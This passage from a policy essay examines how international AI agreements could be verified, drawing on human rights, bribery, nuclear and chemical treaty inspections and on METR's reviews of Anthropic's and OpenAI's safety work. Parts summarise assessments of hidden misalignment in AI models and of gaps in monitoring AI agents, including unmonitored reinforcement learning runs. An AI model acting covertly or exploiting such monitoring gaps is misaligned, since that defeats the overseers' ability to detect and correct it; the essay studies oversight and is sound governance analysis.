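The bribery reviews allow a cleaner comparison, because a company has no say in when foreign examiners visit its home government. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky used this in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018), with surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. Few managers will admit to a bribe, so the survey gave each company a list of ordinary business activities and asked only how many it had engaged in. A random half of the companies got the same list with a bribe added. The difference gives the share that paid:

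share paying bribes = average count with the longer list − average count with the shorter list

For instance, if the averages were 2.3 and 2.1, about 20% of companies would have paid bribes, and nobody would know which ones. Jensen and Malesky found that bribery fell among companies from the convention's member countries once the Working Group began its third round of reviews, which focused on enforcement.

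Using the same Vietnamese surveys, Terrence Chapman, Jensen, Malesky and Scott Wolford found in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021) that companies from countries outside the convention bribed more as their competitors cut back. Surveys from one country cannot show that this happens everywhere, but an AI agreement that left out a major developer's home country would clearly risk a similar effect.

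### An outside review of Anthropic

No treaty body reviews AI developers, but some developers let outsiders read their safety reports. METR, a non-profit, has done more of this work than anyone else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages. Its first part argues that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting in secret, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably catch much of what remained.

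Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to pose a higher one. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This doubt matters more for the future than the verdict on July, because the models' limited capabilities will provide less reassurance as they improve.

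Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report and had no access to the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

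These reviewers judged whether the case was good enough, which the Paris experts are not allowed to do. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. In response, Anthropic planned changes, which METR took into account in a second review.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had far more information this time. It worked with internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic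 was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Readers cannot fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is legitimate, and a chemical inspector would recognise it, but it also serves the company's interests.

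### Assessors inside the companies

The terms for outside evaluators have improved quickly. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. By October, six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic and could use its internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

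Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what the six publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

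OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An open-ended delay could do as much damage as a veto when new models appear every few months, so a treaty should set a maximum, perhaps 30 days.

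| Review | Who picks the reviewers | What they can see | Who controls publication | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Human Rights Committee | Parties elect them | The report and outside submissions | The committee | Expected, with published grades |
| Paris Agreement | Secretariat, from experts whom governments nominate | The report and the country's answers | Secretariat publishes | Must take part in questioning, but may keep its target |
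| OECD Working Group on Bribery | The group | Interviews and a visit | The group; the country cannot block it | Reports back, usually after two years |
| METR's October review | Anthropic invited METR | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact | None in law |
| METR team at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most internal systems | METR, subject to narrow redactions | None in law |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | An agreed scope | Assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay | None in law |

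The embedded teams have much more access than the human rights committee and probably more than the bribery examiners, who visit for days rather than months. But the material they can't see still matters. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will try to share them when the stakes justify it. The embedded team also keeps its work from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. The worry about leaks has some basis, since METR's *Updates* list two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

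The weak point of such reviews is the reviewers' independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

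According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes donations but no payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. It has also published criticism that a captured reviewer would probably have softened. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic chose METR and could decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a government cannot dismiss the Human Rights Committee after a bad review.

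Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence on this point. The law there required polluting plants to hire and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report that these auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers ran an experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, they assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants polluted less afterward.

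Smoke is much easier to measure than misalignment, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But random assignment avoids the selection problem in the human rights studies, and the remedy is simple to copy. Instead of hiring their own auditors, as under the White House Accord, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign each of them an auditor at random from an approved list. The list would be short at first because only a handful of organisations are qualified.

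A duty to answer findings would be the least burdensome requirement. Companies already respond when it suits them. One employee each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. They found that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the tests began, and METR published the results in October. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It might have done so anyway, but the public can at least compare the finding with the company's response.

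A treaty could require a developer to answer each recommendation in writing within, say, 60 days, either describing what it has changed or explaining why it refused. The national authority would receive the unredacted review, so that someone outside the company could judge whether the reply addressed the parts withheld from the public.

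## Sending inspectors, routinely and on suspicion

Reviewing a report can reveal contradictions in it, but not a building it leaves out. Treaties on nuclear material and chemical weapons therefore let inspectors enter sites on a regular schedule, and sometimes at short notice when somebody suspects cheating. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, likewise states that AI developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside checks.

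### Routine nuclear inspections

IAEA inspectors begin with the operator's accounts. They compare them with the reports the state has sent, then count and measure some of the material. Measuring everything would take too long, so they pick items at random, and a formula gives roughly how many they need:

items to check = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of items in the store, *d* is the number a thief would have to empty to get one significant quantity (8 kg of plutonium), and β is the risk the inspectors will accept of missing the theft. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, so the thief must empty four. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of those four (β = 0.1), inspectors must check 88 cans.

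With seals and cameras, inspectors don't have to repeat their measurements at every visit. An inspector closes a container with a seal that nobody can open and restore without leaving a trace, and a camera records the room. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, the earlier measurement still holds. Otherwise, the inspectors have to measure again.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA's "timeliness goals" are to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. A similar goal for AI would be very short, since the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass MIRI's upper limit in seven hours. Monthly visits could show that a developer had broken the limit but would almost always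 come too late to prevent it, so continuous monitoring would matter more than it does for uranium.

Accounting also works less well as plants get bigger. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants have to rely more on watching the process than on the final balance.

### What changed after Iraq

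Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly went where states had declared nuclear material. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had visited regularly, but they had seen only the buildings with declared material.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must declare not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can identify specks of enriched uranium long after the equipment is gone. As of June 2025, 144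 states allowed such visits, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

The IAEA now combines accounts, inspections, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws lessons for AI from this combination but warns that the analogy has significant limits. One obvious limit is that a finished training run leaves no particles for inspectors to sample. The wider declarations would carry over better. An AI agreement could require them for chip factories as well as data centres, so that inspectors could ask questions before a training run was declared.

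Inspection powers don't help if the host state won't let inspectors in. North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993, and Iran has refused access to important sites since 2025.

### A chemical challenge inspection, hour by hour

The OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017, all of sites that parties had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* also lets any party demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The detailed steps are in an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

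The accusing country sends its request to the OPCW's council and Director-General. In the request, it names the country to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the kind of site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team travels. The Director-General chooses the inspectors, none of whom may be a national of either country.

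The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

The two sides then have to agree on a boundary. The accuser has drawn a perimeter around the site, and the host can accept it or propose a wider one that contains all of it. Either way, the host must bring the team to a perimeter within 36 hours of landing. If they still disagree, they can negotiate for another 72 hours, after which the host's line becomes final. The host must let the team inside the accuser's original perimeter by the end of that time, 108 hours after landing. (At most declared plants the team reaches the perimeter within 24 hours and goes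 in after a briefing of up to three hours.)

While the argument continues, the host has to record every vehicle that leaves. Once the inspectors arrive, they watch the exits themselves and can search departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. They can also sample air and soil in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

Inside the site, inspectors get managed access, which means the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or restrict laboratory analysis to whether a listed chemical is present. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a cover. It may cite national security or constitutional limits on searches, but not to conceal a breach.

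The team can stay for 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. Without an extension, the time from notice to departure is at most 12 + 108 + 84 = 204 hours, or eight and a half days. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection and must describe how well the host cooperated. The council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused the procedure. If the accuser did, the council can consider making it pay for the inspection.

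These rules would need changes for AI. Nerve agent can leave traces in soil and concrete, but a developer can erase a data centre's logs in minutes, well within the 108 hours. A chemical inspector loses little when the host logs off its computers, but an inspector at a data centre would lose most of the evidence. The host would have to preserve its records from the moment it received notice, and inspectors would need to monitor the network cables as well as the gates.

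### Why no party has ever asked for one

The convention has been in force for 29 years, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no party has yet requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden) examines the usual explanations for this, using the case in which a request should have been easiest. On 7 April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a building in Douma, killing about 43 people. The United States, Britain and France could have requested an inspection, but a week later they attacked three sites they connected with Syria's chemical weapons, firing 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre near Damascus alone.

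A state may avoid requesting an inspection because it must give the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or an intercepted phone line. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of making chemical weapons but never requested an inspection, and the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker suspected that this was why. Greengarden thinks this concern mattered little in Syria's case, because victims had posted many videos of the attacks on social media. But a video of an attack does not show which building the chlorine came from, so accusers may still have needed to protect their evidence about Barzah.

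Fear of retaliation also discourages countries from requesting inspections. The accused country or its friends can demand one in return, perhaps of a sensitive military site. Greengarden suggests that several countries should file the request together, and expects the council to block spiteful counter-requests. That seems optimistic, because blocking a request takes 31 votes, a threshold that protects malicious requests as well as well-founded ones.

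The fear of finding nothing best fits the Syrian case. OPCW inspectors had already been to Barzah under a special council decision. Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017, postponed it for security reasons, and let the team in on 25 February, more than five weeks later. The inspectors did not see every area. Their two inspections before the strike found no listed chemicals, but chlorine, a common industrial chemical, is not listed. Another clean result would have let President Assad claim innocence. Greengarden replies that the convention sets no limit on requests, so the accusers could have asked again. Legally they could, but each inspection that found nothing would have made the next request harder to defend.

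The accusers also had ways to get inspectors in without a formal accusation, which governments usually prefer. The council had ordered the Barzah visits without anyone invoking the challenge procedure, and an OPCW fact-finding team was already on its way to Douma. There is also a legal dispute over when a party can invoke the challenge procedure. China, Iran and Russia have held that it must first exhaust all consultations, while the EU reads the text as only encouraging them.

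The right to demand an inspection on suspicion may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. But designers of an AI agreement should not expect governments to use a procedure that begins with an accusation. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without alleging anything, and both did so for years. A similar yearly allowance would make inspecting an American or Chinese data centre routine, and finding nothing would not embarrass anyone.

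### Voting to start an inspection

The yearly number in MIRI's draft treaty is a limit on challenge inspections, which still require a suspicion and a vote. *If Anyone Builds It* sets out the terms in Article X of the draft.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Article X of MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can begin the process | Any party | Any party, or the council acting on the agency's own analysis |
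| Council vote | Inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members stop it | Inspection needs a majority, or 8 of 15 if all members vote |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after the team lands | 24 hours after the agency calls the inspection |
| Inspectors | No nationals of accuser or accused | Both accuser and accused must approve them |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in one party's territory, which the council can change |

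The draft is much faster than the chemical convention and, unlike the convention, lets the agency's own analysts start the inspection process. But it shifts the burden of persuasion to the accuser, so abstentions, which help the accuser under the convention, help the accused under Article X. This matters because governments that trade with both sides tend to abstain.

Syria shows how much this voting rule matters. Greengarden lists 12 members of the OPCW's council that had condemned Syria and supported the strikes. If the United States, Britain and France had jointly requested an inspection, they could not have voted. But if the other nine had refused to block it, at most 29 members would have remained to do so, two short of the 31 required. If the rule had instead required a majority in favour, the 12 would have needed the support of nine more members.

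Such a majority is possible. In November 2016 the council voted to inspect Barzah with 28 votes, exactly the two thirds it needed, over the opposition of Russia, China, Iran and Sudan. But inspectors did not enter until 15 weeks later. A government that needs a majority to get an inspection also has to share its evidence with more governments, including some friendly to the suspect. If it loses the vote, the suspect appears cleared even though nobody has visited the site.

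Requiring a vote before an inspection spares countries from nuisance inspections and spreads responsibility for the accusation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never come into force, requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. States with secrets to protect may refuse to sign a treaty that makes inspections easier to approve. In the two-member council described in MIRI's research paper, however, the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. An AI agreement between those two would need the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule or a fixed allowance of inspections.

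### What an AI inspector could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into four parts. The inspector must establish that declared models came from the declared training, that they have the claimed properties, that known data centres used their chips for nothing else, and that no large data centres are hidden. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so making the others strong is of limited use.

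Counting chips is the simplest method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries register their AI chips, and that inspectors check serial numbers on a random sample and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. The formula for plutonium cans also applies to chips. If someone has taken 1,000 chips from a hall of 100,000, inspectors who check about 300 have a 95% chance of noticing. To have the same chance of noticing the loss of 16, the most that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, they would have to check about 17,000, so they need the cameras to catch small diversions.

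Counting the chips shows where they are but not what they were used for. To let inspectors check their use, the developer keeps a log of each job and saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspector picks a stretch of training between two copies, reruns it with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the later copy. If a tenth of the stretches are false, rerunning 30 at random would expose at least one about 96% of the time. It is hard to find a computer for the reruns that both sides trust, since it has to hold the developer's most valuable secrets. Chips also round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the inspector has to allow for small mismatches, which a cheating developer might exploit.

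The inspector then adds up the verified jobs and compares them with what the chips could have done:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours in verified jobs

The earlier example, a run of 100,000 H100s for 90 days, comes to 216 million chip-hours. If the inspector verified 95% of them, the remaining 10.8 million would be enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same efficiency, which is above the EU's threshold and 15 times MIRI's upper limit. In big data centres, as in big plutonium plants, a small percentage error can hide a serious breach.

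Hardware could reduce the error. In a process called attestation, a chip uses a stored secret key to sign a statement of its location or the code it ran. Anyone who extracts the key can forge these statements, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a determined state. Separate devices could instead record the traffic between chips or their power use, and a tamper-proof case could enclose the whole unit. Baker and colleagues prefer external devices for chips already in use, because engineers could add them later and both countries could examine the design.

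Limiting the connections between chips is a cruder option. Training requires moving far more data between machines than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a slow link to the outside. The group could then serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run, and inspectors would not have to read the code it runs.

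An inspector evaluating a model must know that it is the one in use. A digital fingerprint of the weights can establish this if a protected area of the chip both calculates the fingerprint and runs the test. Neither side then sees the other's secrets. This would not solve the older problem that no test can certify a model as safe.

Interviews need no new technology. The chemical convention already lets inspectors question staff, and hiding a secret training project would require many people to give the same false account. Scher adds that the United States has kept full-time resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and that AI companies could have resident inspectors too. Scher also lists lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

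| Method | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, counts and cameras | Yes, within about a year | Needs physical access |
| Interviews and resident inspectors | Yes | People can lie or stay loyal |
| Rerunning parts of a declared job | Pilots only | Needs a computer both sides trust |
| Signed statements from chips | Partly; not secure against a strong state | A stolen key allows forgery |
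| Traffic recorders and tamper-proof cases | Prototypes | Inspectors must trust whoever made them |
| Evaluations in a protected area | Basic versions | Weak science of testing |

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure location checks on chips were at least two years away. Those two years have passed, with modest progress. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on the location, buyers and use of exported chips that could be in place in about a year. Exporters or accredited auditors could carry out some of them, so American export controls could serve as a trial for a treaty. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which reruns work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing. At the test site, a government-funded team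 tries to defeat the devices and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo's optimism is unsurprising because it builds this equipment, but the site does provide hostile testing, which these methods have lacked.

The most recent study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), has authors from China and the West. They distinguish verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity. They call for joint research on tools that both countries could trust. That would be a sensible first project even without a treaty, since neither country is likely to accept a sealed box that the other designed alone.

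### Data centres that nobody declares

Finding hidden sites is the hardest of the four tasks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site could become before each method of control failed. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones from the factory remain fairly effective, because so few companies can make the chips. The search for existing chips fails first. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Its search covered only large facilities, so a determined government could do better. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

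Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size would pass MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days but would take nearly ten months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. An agreement with a high threshold is therefore much easier to check than one with a low threshold. Bans on research are even harder to check. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and knows of no method that could find every cluster that small.

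### How much to reveal

An inspector who sees more can be surer of compliance but also learns more secrets. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the Soviet government saw every visit as a chance for inspectors to spy. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty reached later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have required inspections.

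The article applies this to a possible agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses an enemy could use in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the difficulty depends on the technology. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and the factory around it is full of legitimate secrets. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but customers, scientists and intelligence agencies may all use the same chips.

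An inspector checking a declared training run might learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. The article calls for "filterability", meaning that the system must separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and the host must be able to confirm what inspectors collected and kept. A promise to ignore the other information is not enough. Whether filterability is possible against a hostile state remains conjecture.

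According to the article, AI makes the trade-off harder because improvements can undermine each other. Better analysis helps inspectors detect a forbidden run, but it also lets them infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking totals, especially when they combine those totals with satellite images and job advertisements. A host must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data it hands over today. It will therefore share less, which leaves more doubt and lets domestic opponents of the agreement demand even more intrusive checks.

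Lawfare offers a technical answer in which a country runs an agreed program on its private data and uses cryptographic methods to prove to the other side that the result is genuine, without showing the data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong also favours tamper-evident records and cryptographic proof, so the idea has support in both the United States and China. It protects well against theft of code and weights but less well against inference, since even a true yes-or-no answer reveals something, and many answers reveal more. It also requires trust in the chip that produces the proof, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of relying on chips' built-in security.

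Managed access suggests a way to limit the damage. Chemical inspectors may learn only whether a listed substance is present, and an AI inspector might learn only whether a run stayed below its declared size. Parties could agree in advance on the number of such questions and require inspectors to delete the underlying data after a set period. This would leave some doubt, as three inspections a year would have in 1963. But because the parties failed to agree then, underground testing remained without limits or inspections, which was hardly better for a government worried about Soviet tests.

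### The case against trying

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether. On political grounds, they argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China trails in AI models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They compare the Chinese violations they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and with Soviet cheating during the Cold War.

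They also argue that verification is impossible in principle. Arms control counts weapons, but AI is a general-purpose tool, and the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inventory would show. They say inspectors can neither check nor cap the things that matter, which are computing time, model weights and talent. (A footnote discloses that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, after a conversation with one of the two.) They point out that existing chip controls work poorly. A Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They want the United States to deny China chips, tools and cloud access unilaterally.

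The argument about the phishing campaign is right, and it rules out a treaty that tries to police each use of a model, but not limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks and leave logs that inspectors can test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) had concluded a year earlier that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on much of what they call impossible, because to keep restricted chips and cloud services from China, including chips already sold, the United States would have to know where the chips are and who is using them.

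Expecting China to cheat is as much a reason for strict inspections as for rejecting a treaty, since countries that trust each other have less need of inspectors. A better objection is that inspectors can only establish the facts. Under the Treaty of Versailles, detecting violations achieved nothing when no government would act on them.

The point about the leader's incentives is the hardest to answer. The War on the Rocks article concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to let its rival monitor it. But opinion in the American industry may be shifting. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

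## Hearing complaints from people and organisations against states

Governments rarely accuse each other. None has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Human Rights Committee, which can hear complaints between states, has never received such a complaint. People outside government have less to lose, because a prisoner or a campaign group has no trade deal to protect and no military bases that the accused state could demand to inspect in return. Several treaties therefore let outsiders submit complaints about a state, which lawyers call communications, to a treaty body.

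Drafters have to decide who may complain, whether complainants must show harm to themselves, and whether they must go to national courts first. They also have to decide whether a state accepts complaints by joining the treaty or must consent separately, and what the outcome obliges the state to do. Most of these choices affect admissibility, the conditions a complaint must meet before anyone examines its substance.

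Suppose that under an AI agreement Country A declares that a developer's training run will stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. A research group in Country B concludes from satellite images and electricity data that the developer ran 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the earlier calculation. The developer is not a party to the agreement, so the group files a complaint against Country A for allowing the run.

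### The Human Rights Committee

The Human Rights Committee hears individual complaints under an optional protocol to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant has 175 parties but the protocol has only 116, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). The United States has joined only the covenant, and China has ratified neither. If an AI agreement also made its complaints procedure optional, the United States and China, which have the leading developers, would probably not accept it.

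Only individuals may complain, and they must claim to be victims of a breach by a state that had jurisdiction over them. They must first have tried every national remedy that is available, effective and reasonably quick. The committee rejects complaints that are anonymous or abusive, or that another international body is already examining.

Staff in Geneva screen incoming complaints. The UN's human rights committees registered about 15% of the complaints they processed in 2023, according to *Situation du système des organes conventionnels des droits de l'homme* (2024). The state has six months to answer a registered complaint, and the complainant can then comment. The committee usually decides admissibility and substance together, in private and based on written submissions. It calls its decisions on the substance "views". If it finds a breach, it recommends a remedy, such as compensation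 or a new investigation, and gives the state 180 days to report what it has done in response. Views are not legally binding, though the committee expects states to follow them in good faith.

Complaints decided on the substance nearly always succeed. In March 2026 the committee found violations in all 34 such complaints. It declared another 11 inadmissible and closed 20 without a decision.

The official figures for 2024 are misleading. They list 356 complaints as violations and 29 as inadmissible. CCPR Centre's *The United Nations Human Rights Committee's Jurisprudence* (2025) traces most of the error to a batch of 252 complaints from Italians serving life sentences for mafia crimes. The official figures included the whole batch as violations, but the committee had found violations in only 26 and declared 208 inadmissible. By the Centre's count, the committee declared 237 of that year's 444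 complaints inadmissible, found violations in 131 and no violation in three, and closed the other 73.

In July 2025 the committee had a backlog of more than 1,000 complaints, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Holds Emergency Meeting with States Parties* (2025). It dealt with 51 at that month's session, according to ReliefWeb, and 65 at the next, in March 2026. With two such sessions a year, clearing 1,000 complaints would take more than eight years, even with no new ones. Some of the complaints before the committee in March dated from 2017 (UN Geneva, 2026). Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* gives an older figure, an average of six years per complaint.

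Compliance is poor. The committee grades what states do about its views on the same A to E scale that it uses for country reviews. In 2024 it graded 35 recommendations from ten cases:

| Grade | Meaning | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Largely satisfactory | 3 | 9% |
| B | Partially satisfactory | 5 | 14% |
| C | Not satisfactory | 24 | 69% |
| D | No cooperation | 0 | 0% |
| E | Contrary to the recommendation | 3 | 9% |

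Ten cases are a small sample, but the share of A grades was even lower in 2022 and 2023. States did especially badly on compensation and other reparations, where 10 of the 12 recommendations got a C.

The research group's complaint would fail immediately because the group is not an individual. One of its members could sign instead but would still have to be a victim. In 1996 the committee rejected a complaint about French nuclear tests in the Pacific because the islanders who brought it had not shown a real threat to their own lives. It has since accepted that a diffuse danger can have victims. In 2022 it upheld a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders over climate change, but they could point to flooded graves and damaged crops. Someone complaining about an oversized training run would have no comparable damage to point to until the model did harm.

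Complainants in Country B would also have to show that Country A had jurisdiction over them. In 2024 the committee held Australia responsible for asylum seekers detained in Nauru because Australia had so much control over the detention there. Country A has no such control over people abroad whom a model might hurt. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took a broader view of jurisdiction in 2021. It accepted that a state's carbon emissions could bring children in other countries within that state's jurisdiction, but rejected their complaint because they had not tried the national courts first. The research group would also have to try Country A's courts first, where the government could refuse to produce the training logs on grounds of national security.

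The state could still be responsible if a private company did the training. In a Colombian case, the committee held the state responsible for a disappearance carried out by paramilitaries because the state had failed to investigate.

Even if the complaint were admissible, the 90-day training run would end before Country A's six-month deadline to respond. The committee can act quickly only by requesting interim measures, usually asking a state to delay an irreversible step such as deporting the complainant. The UN committees granted 163 of 501 applications for such measures in 2023. An AI committee could similarly ask a state to preserve the developer's logs, which is more likely to happen than a pause in training because it costs far less.

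### The Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions, and go to court over them. It has 48 parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, including the EU. Its Compliance Committee has nine unpaid, independent members and the most open complaints procedure of the three considered here.

Any person or organisation from any country may complain, even if they have not suffered harm. A state accepts the complaints procedure when it joins, although it may opt out for up to four years. The committee takes national remedies into account but can hear a complaint if they are too slow or plainly inadequate. It refuses complaints that are anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or outside the convention.

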